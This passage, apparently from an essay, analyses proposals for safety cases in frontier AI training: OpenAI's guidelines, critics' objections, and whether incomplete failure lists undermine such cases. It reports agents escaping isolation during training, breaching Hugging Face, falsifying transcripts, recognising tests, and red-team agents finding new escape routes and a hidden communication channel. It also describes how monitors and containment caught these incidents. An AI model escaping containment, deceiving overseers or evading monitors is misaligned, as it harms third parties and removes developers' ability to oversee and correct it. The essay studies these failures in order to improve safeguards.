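On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring companies to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. This was less than a full safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that full safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

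Under the guidelines, developers should watch for models that recognise tests, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and monitor agents live with systems able to pause a run automatically. They should also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, which is a direct response to the falsified transcripts. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that the guidelines include written dissents, in which staff explain how a run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Dissents are a sensible answer to Leveson if dissenters can stop or at least delay a run.

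The guidelines include the heading "Residual risk completeness", so OpenAI recognised the problem. thezvi still worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of working through a list of known problems. He thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement if the company followed it fully, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an agent's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something prevented it.

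The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's use inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues had complained of the opposite gap, and also warned against splitting a case into stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, goes further than the guidelines. The company says that it has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Outsiders would need to read those cases to know whether they contain real arguments.

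Around the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an industry-wide rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of ability. The proposal puts the burden of evidence on developers, as Akash wanted in 2023, but leaves open who would enforce it. Governments have not taken on that role. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) accepts that risks now appear during development, but the British institute says it does not want to impose requirements.

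Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later worked on the METR investigation, predicted in January 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. By this he meant thorough arguments that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low. He expected the necessary security and research to slow a company down more than it would accept. In September, OpenAI treated such cases as a distant goal, which is consistent with his forecast. A company can still write something useful without meeting that standard, and the forecast does not rule this out.

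Greenblatt also thinks that safety cases harm a company's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of a project, and that he is describing "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. They are right about what safety cases should be, but he is predicting what companies will do under commercial pressure, and a better definition does not change that pressure. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a related complaint from David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. After he left, he said he thought the company was moving from launch to launch without the care its work needed.

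Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows "even in theory" how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and companies would probably continue as before "with a stamp of approval". He adds that a rule which stops only dangerous releases may act too late, like a driver who waits until the cliff edge to brake. A weak safety case could do harm by reassuring people. But his argument supports stopping earlier or asking for more, and a regulator who stopped development would still need to explain what evidence would let it restart.

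### Does an unlisted failure make every case worthless?

The sweeping version of the criticism is that a safety case proves nothing, because it is only as good as its list of failure modes and nobody can show that the list is complete. This is correct as an argument against certainty, but it would also condemn the safety case for every lift, reactor and aircraft, all of which have incomplete lists. In the worked example, an unlisted route added about 3 percentage points to the risk. That is a good reason not to claim 0.4%, but a regulator who would accept 7% still learned something from the case.

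Developers can also protect people from failures they have not listed, if the protection does not depend on knowing the cause. For example, cutting off internet access blocks an escape whatever the agent's reason for trying. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with internet access cut off. OpenAI's own red-team agents then found more ways out of their isolated machines and another way to communicate, which OpenAI says it has dealt with. So even this barrier has unlisted gaps, but testing found these before they caused an accident.

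Monitoring can also catch a failure that nobody predicted, as the saxagliptin trial caught heart failure. OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one. Better evidence comes from September, when an agent reached the internet in a different way during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is a single event, and the figures come from OpenAI.

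Limited release keeps an unexpected failure small and gives the developer time to learn from it. It does nothing about a failure inside the company, where the July incident began. Recorded doubts help only if somebody has to either resolve them by a certain date or stop the work. OpenAI had the equivalent of an open defeater in late May, when its staff saw that agents were not isolated. If the tests had depended on a written claim that agents were isolated, with a rule to halt when that claim proved false, the tests would not have been running in July and the agents could not have escaped from them.

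The comparison with lifts and reactors has a weakness, however. An omitted hazard in a reactor typically stays hidden until something like an earthquake or a stuck valve exposes it. In July, thousands of capable agents were working at full speed on tasks that some of them could complete only by finding a gap. Such agents may find within days an omission that might go unnoticed for decades in a power plant, so the 10% in the worked example could be far too low for a powerful agent. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also finds that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

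All of these replies also assume that people can still act after the failure appears. Hugging Face could change its passwords and rebuild its servers. Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical robot company could switch off its coding agent within minutes, but the faulty code would still be running in every robot it had sold. If a harm is irreversible, an alert after the event does not make up for failing to list it beforehand, and a developer with an open doubt about such a harm has good reason not to proceed.
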